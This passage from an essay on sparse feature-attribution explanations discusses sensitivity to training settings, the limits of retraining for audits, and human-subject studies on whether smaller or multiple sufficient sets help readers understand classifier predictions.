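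The sets also depend on settings that should matter less. On CIFAR-10, increasing the attack's step size from 5/255 to 6/255 reduced the average set from 13.0% to 7.2% of the image, but at 8/255 the average was 15.1%. Increasing ε from 0.01 to 0.05 reduced the average from 10.2% to 0.9%, although a stronger attack should make sufficiency harder to achieve. Each value required a new training run, so some of this variation may be due to chance. The set size is fixed once training ends, but another run could have produced a very different one.

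Moving the penalty into training has one advantage over a mask search, because developers can use held-out data to measure how much accuracy the model loses with each increase in sparsity. They still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a sparser explanation.

### When a different model is acceptable

This trade is reasonable for someone building a new system who will deploy the retrained network, because the explanations then describe the model that makes the decisions. It is especially attractive if the system needs to withstand small input changes anyway, or has to explain so many decisions that a search taking minutes for each is impractical. The developer should still test the sets with several replacements, given what happened to the 11-pixel sets on MNIST.

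Training a model to have sparse explanations doesn't work for auditing a model that is already in use. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant's postcode a small weight, which is enough to decide borderline cases. If an auditor retrains the model adversarially to get shorter explanations, they may omit the postcode, because adversarial training shrinks the weights of weak features. The explanations would be sparse and correct for the retrained model, but the lender's model would still use the postcode. The same problem applies to anyone who wants to know why an existing model made a particular mistake, or who can't retrain it because they only have access to its outputs.

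Two models can agree on every case for different reasons, as in Zolna and colleagues' example of classifiers that use opposite halves of an image, so checking that these two make the same predictions wouldn't be enough. The auditor has to explain the original model, with whatever settings that requires.

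## Is the smallest explanation the most useful one?

Finding a small explanation of an existing model can require comparing penalty weights, trying several thresholds and repeating long searches. Whether that effort is worthwhile depends on how much the smaller explanation helps a reader. In most papers on sparse attribution, researchers assume that smaller is better, and few test this on people.

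### What users want

For the 2023 version of their paper, Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine users about which properties of a saliency map mattered in their work. Minimality was essential to two of them, nice to have for three and unimportant to four.

The participants' answers depended on what they would use the map for. A computational biologist wanted few features because biological sequences are long. A method developer wanted every relevant feature, because a short list could omit a spurious cue (a feature that occurs with a class in the training data but has no real connection to it). Another participant wanted to see every sufficient set of features for an input.

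The 2022 version describes half-hour interviews with three radiologists, who looked at examples based on chest X-rays. Radiologists are used to background noise in scans and account for it when judging how uncertain a measurement is. Boggust and colleagues therefore suggest that a clean map could make radiologists overconfident, and conclude that plain gradients, despite their specks, may suit radiology better than LIME.

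This argument has a weakness, because the two kinds of noise have different causes. Noise in a scan comes from the measurement, so it indicates how far to trust the image. The specks in a plain gradient map come from the model's gradients and are the same on every run. A radiologist who treated them as measurement uncertainty would also misread the map. It would be more informative to repeat the explanation with other seeds or baselines and mark the parts that change.

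Twelve interviews are too few to estimate how common any of these preferences is, and Boggust and colleagues recruited the radiologists through a colleague at one hospital. The interviews also covered what people would like to see, but did not test whether a smaller map would help them make better decisions.

### Guessing a review's sentiment from a few words

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, did measure performance. Their system selects some of the words in a film review and classifies the review from those words alone. A sorted-mask loss like the one in extremal perturbations controls how many words it selects, and a second penalty favours unbroken phrases. They trained the system five times, to select 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of the text.

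They then took 100 correctly classified reviews and showed people only the selected words. Ellipses of random length replaced the rest, so nobody could tell how long the review was. Participants guessed whether the review was positive or negative and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Other participants saw random phrases with the same total length. None of the 110 participants saw the same review twice, since someone who saw several versions could piece together most of the text.

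The table gives the percentage of correct guesses. From 20% upwards, each figure is the average of the percentages for negative and positive reviews:

| Share of text shown | Words chosen by the system | Random phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 63 |
| 20% | 69 | 67 |
| 30% | 77 | 70 |
| 40% | 81 | 71 |
| 50% | 81 | 74 |

At 10% of the text, the words the system chose helped participants no more than random words did, and didn't make them more confident. Accuracy was two points lower with the system's words, but that gap could be chance, because the significance test that Shen and colleagues report compares which answers people gave, not how often they were right. Accuracy levelled off at around 40% of the text, whereas most earlier work on these reviews selected 10 to 30%.

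The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length, because selections of different lengths, such as 10% and 40%, come from separately trained models.

The task also measures how well the words convey the review, not just how well they explain the classifier. Shen and colleagues give an example in which the system correctly predicts "positive" but relies on the word "life-affirming", which sounds positive but doesn't express the writer's opinion. They think selecting such words confuses readers. But if the classifier really relied on that word, the selection correctly explains the prediction and reveals a weakness. Showing more of the review would help readers guess the sentiment but make them more likely to miss that weakness.

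### Keeping the model fixed

A cleaner experiment would give different readers explanations of different sizes for the same prediction from the same model. Research from 2025 and 2026 comes close but leaves the question open. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), on explaining predictions with typical examples, notes that researchers still need to test how explanation size affects people's performance and response time. An older experiment described in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, varied the number of features in the model itself.

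Some researchers replace human readers with simulated ones. *CoAX* (2026) simulates people learning to understand a model of wine quality. Showing more attributes of each wine lowered their understanding when they had no explanation, but raised it when they also had attribution scores. This suggests a longer attribution isn't always a burden, at least for a simulated reader. Language models are a less reliable substitute. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can answer from what they already know about the task rather than from the explanation.

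An explanation's size may also matter less than whether people benefit from feature attributions at all. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 288 people decided on loan applications with different kinds of help from an AI system. Those who saw feature-based explanations were no more accurate than those who had other kinds of help.

### The case for a small explanation

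There is better evidence that long explanations take more effort, though it comes from other kinds of explanation. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) tested 600 people and found that they were less satisfied with more complex written rules and tended to be less accurate with longer ones. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) found that introducing new concepts in the rules slowed people down in both settings tested, while adding lines had a statistically significant effect on their speed in only one.

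Too much information can be worse than none. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), people predicted what a game-playing AI would do next. At three decision points, the group that saw every type of explanation was the least accurate and the group that saw none was the most accurate. The group that saw everything also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for all other groups combined.

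The strongest argument for minimality is that a reader can test a small set. Checking that a set of ten words is both sufficient and 1-minimal takes only 11 runs of the model. A reader can't test a map of 50,176 small scores this way, because removing one pixel may change the output too little to confirm or refute its score. Strange evidence is also easier to notice in a small set. A reader would notice if most of the pixels that identify a traffic light were in the sky, but could easily overlook them in a map that is faintly coloured all over.

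However, these advantages don't require the smallest set. Cutting 300 features to ten lets a person check each one, but cutting ten to eight makes little difference. *LEMON* (2021), on explaining whether two database records describe the same thing, uses five features by default because its authors consider that a reasonable number to read. In its tests, faithfulness changed little for any number from three upwards. It would be hard to justify many hours of tuning just to remove two more features, especially if the result depended on a narrow range of penalty weights.

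### When one small set hides another

Suppose a network can recognise pneumonia from the lung alone or from just a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays. If the label is smaller than the lung, the minimum set contains only the label, and a doctor may wrongly conclude that the network ignores the lung. If the label is larger, the minimum set contains only the lung, and the doctor has no reason to suspect the label. The method developer wanted to avoid this second mistake, but making the explanation smaller can't prevent it.

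In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), Shitole, Li and colleagues examined how common such alternatives are. They divided each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for subset-minimal groups of patches that kept at least 90% of a VGG network's original confidence. For 80% of the photographs, they found a group of ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the image.

They also counted the different groups of patches in each photograph, but their results conflict. In one table, their most thorough search found an average of 1.87 groups with no patches in common, and most often found two. In another, the same search found only one group for 79% of the photographs and more than one for about 18%. When groups could share one patch, the second table gives at least two groups for about 31%. Even the lower figures mean that alternatives are common enough to matter.

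A reader shown one sufficient set of features may wrongly assume that there are no others. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of mistake on 200 people, using models that estimate disease risk. One explanation was a plot of how the prediction changes with two of the seven features, picked at random from those the model used. Participants had to judge whether these two were the most influential of the seven. The correct answer was that they couldn't tell from the plot.

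People understood these plots and charts of feature importance best, but they were also the most likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them, and those who did were overconfident. Xuan and colleagues didn't test sufficient sets, but a set of two words out of a hundred could lead to the same mistake. Short explanations aren't always misleading, though. Counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to the input that would produce the desired result, were harder to understand but misled people less.

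### One set, several sets or a ranking

In the earlier beer-review model, either "wonderful" or the three fruits together are enough for a positive rating. Suppose a review contains all four words and a reader wants to know how the model would rate it without "wonderful".

The minimum set contains only "wonderful", so the reader would probably expect the prediction to change. It wouldn't, because the three fruits are still there. A reader who sees both sets can answer correctly.

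A ranking gives more detail but doesn't solve the problem. The linear surrogate with half of the words hidden scored "wonderful" at 0.875 and each fruit at 0.125. Its intercept, the value it predicts with none of the words, is −0.0625. Without "wonderful", the surrogate therefore predicts −0.0625 + 3 × 0.125, or about 0.31, but the true output is 1. The scores don't show that the fruits work only as a group. The two sets, however, don't show how much each word matters on average. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that a short list of selected features may be simpler for a non-technical reader but omits how strongly each one influences the model.

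Shitole and colleagues tested a graph that starts with three groups of image patches, chosen to overlap as little as possible, and shows how the network's confidence falls as patches are removed from each group. Sixty engineering students saw either this graph or a heat map, made by Grad-CAM or by a mask-search method called I-GOS. For each of ten photographs, they predicted which of two partly hidden versions the network would classify with more confidence.

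The average score was 8.6 out of 10 with the graph, 5.3 with Grad-CAM and 5.4 with I-GOS. Guessing would give 5. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later account of this work, reports that students averaged 57% before they saw the graph and that neither heat map improved significantly on having no explanation. Students who used the graph were also less confident when they were wrong than when they were right, whereas the heat-map groups were about equally confident in both cases.

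The difference is large, but the task suited the graph. Students answered questions about partly hidden images, and the graph contains the network's confidence for many such images. They could also click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. According to the later account, the task also used images with several explanations, where a single heat map is weakest.

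A follow-up with 40 more students separated some of these effects. One group saw the starting sets and could click to highlight them, but didn't see the graph of what happens when patches are removed. They answered faster than those with the full graph but got significantly fewer questions right. The full display therefore helped partly by showing how the patches in a set work together, not only by showing more than one set. Neither experiment included a group that saw just one minimal set, so they don't establish how much a second set adds.

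Showing more sets also gives readers more to read. In *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (2020), 18 of the 19 participants who named an advantage of seeing additional explanations cited the extra information, but 15 of the 21 who named a drawback mentioned the extra analysis and mental effort.

A compromise would be to show one small set first, state how many others the search found, and let the reader open them. But a search that finds no others doesn't prove the first set is the only one. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) proves that deciding whether a different minimal set exists is DP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. For a large image, the display can usually show only that the search found no other set and how long it ran.
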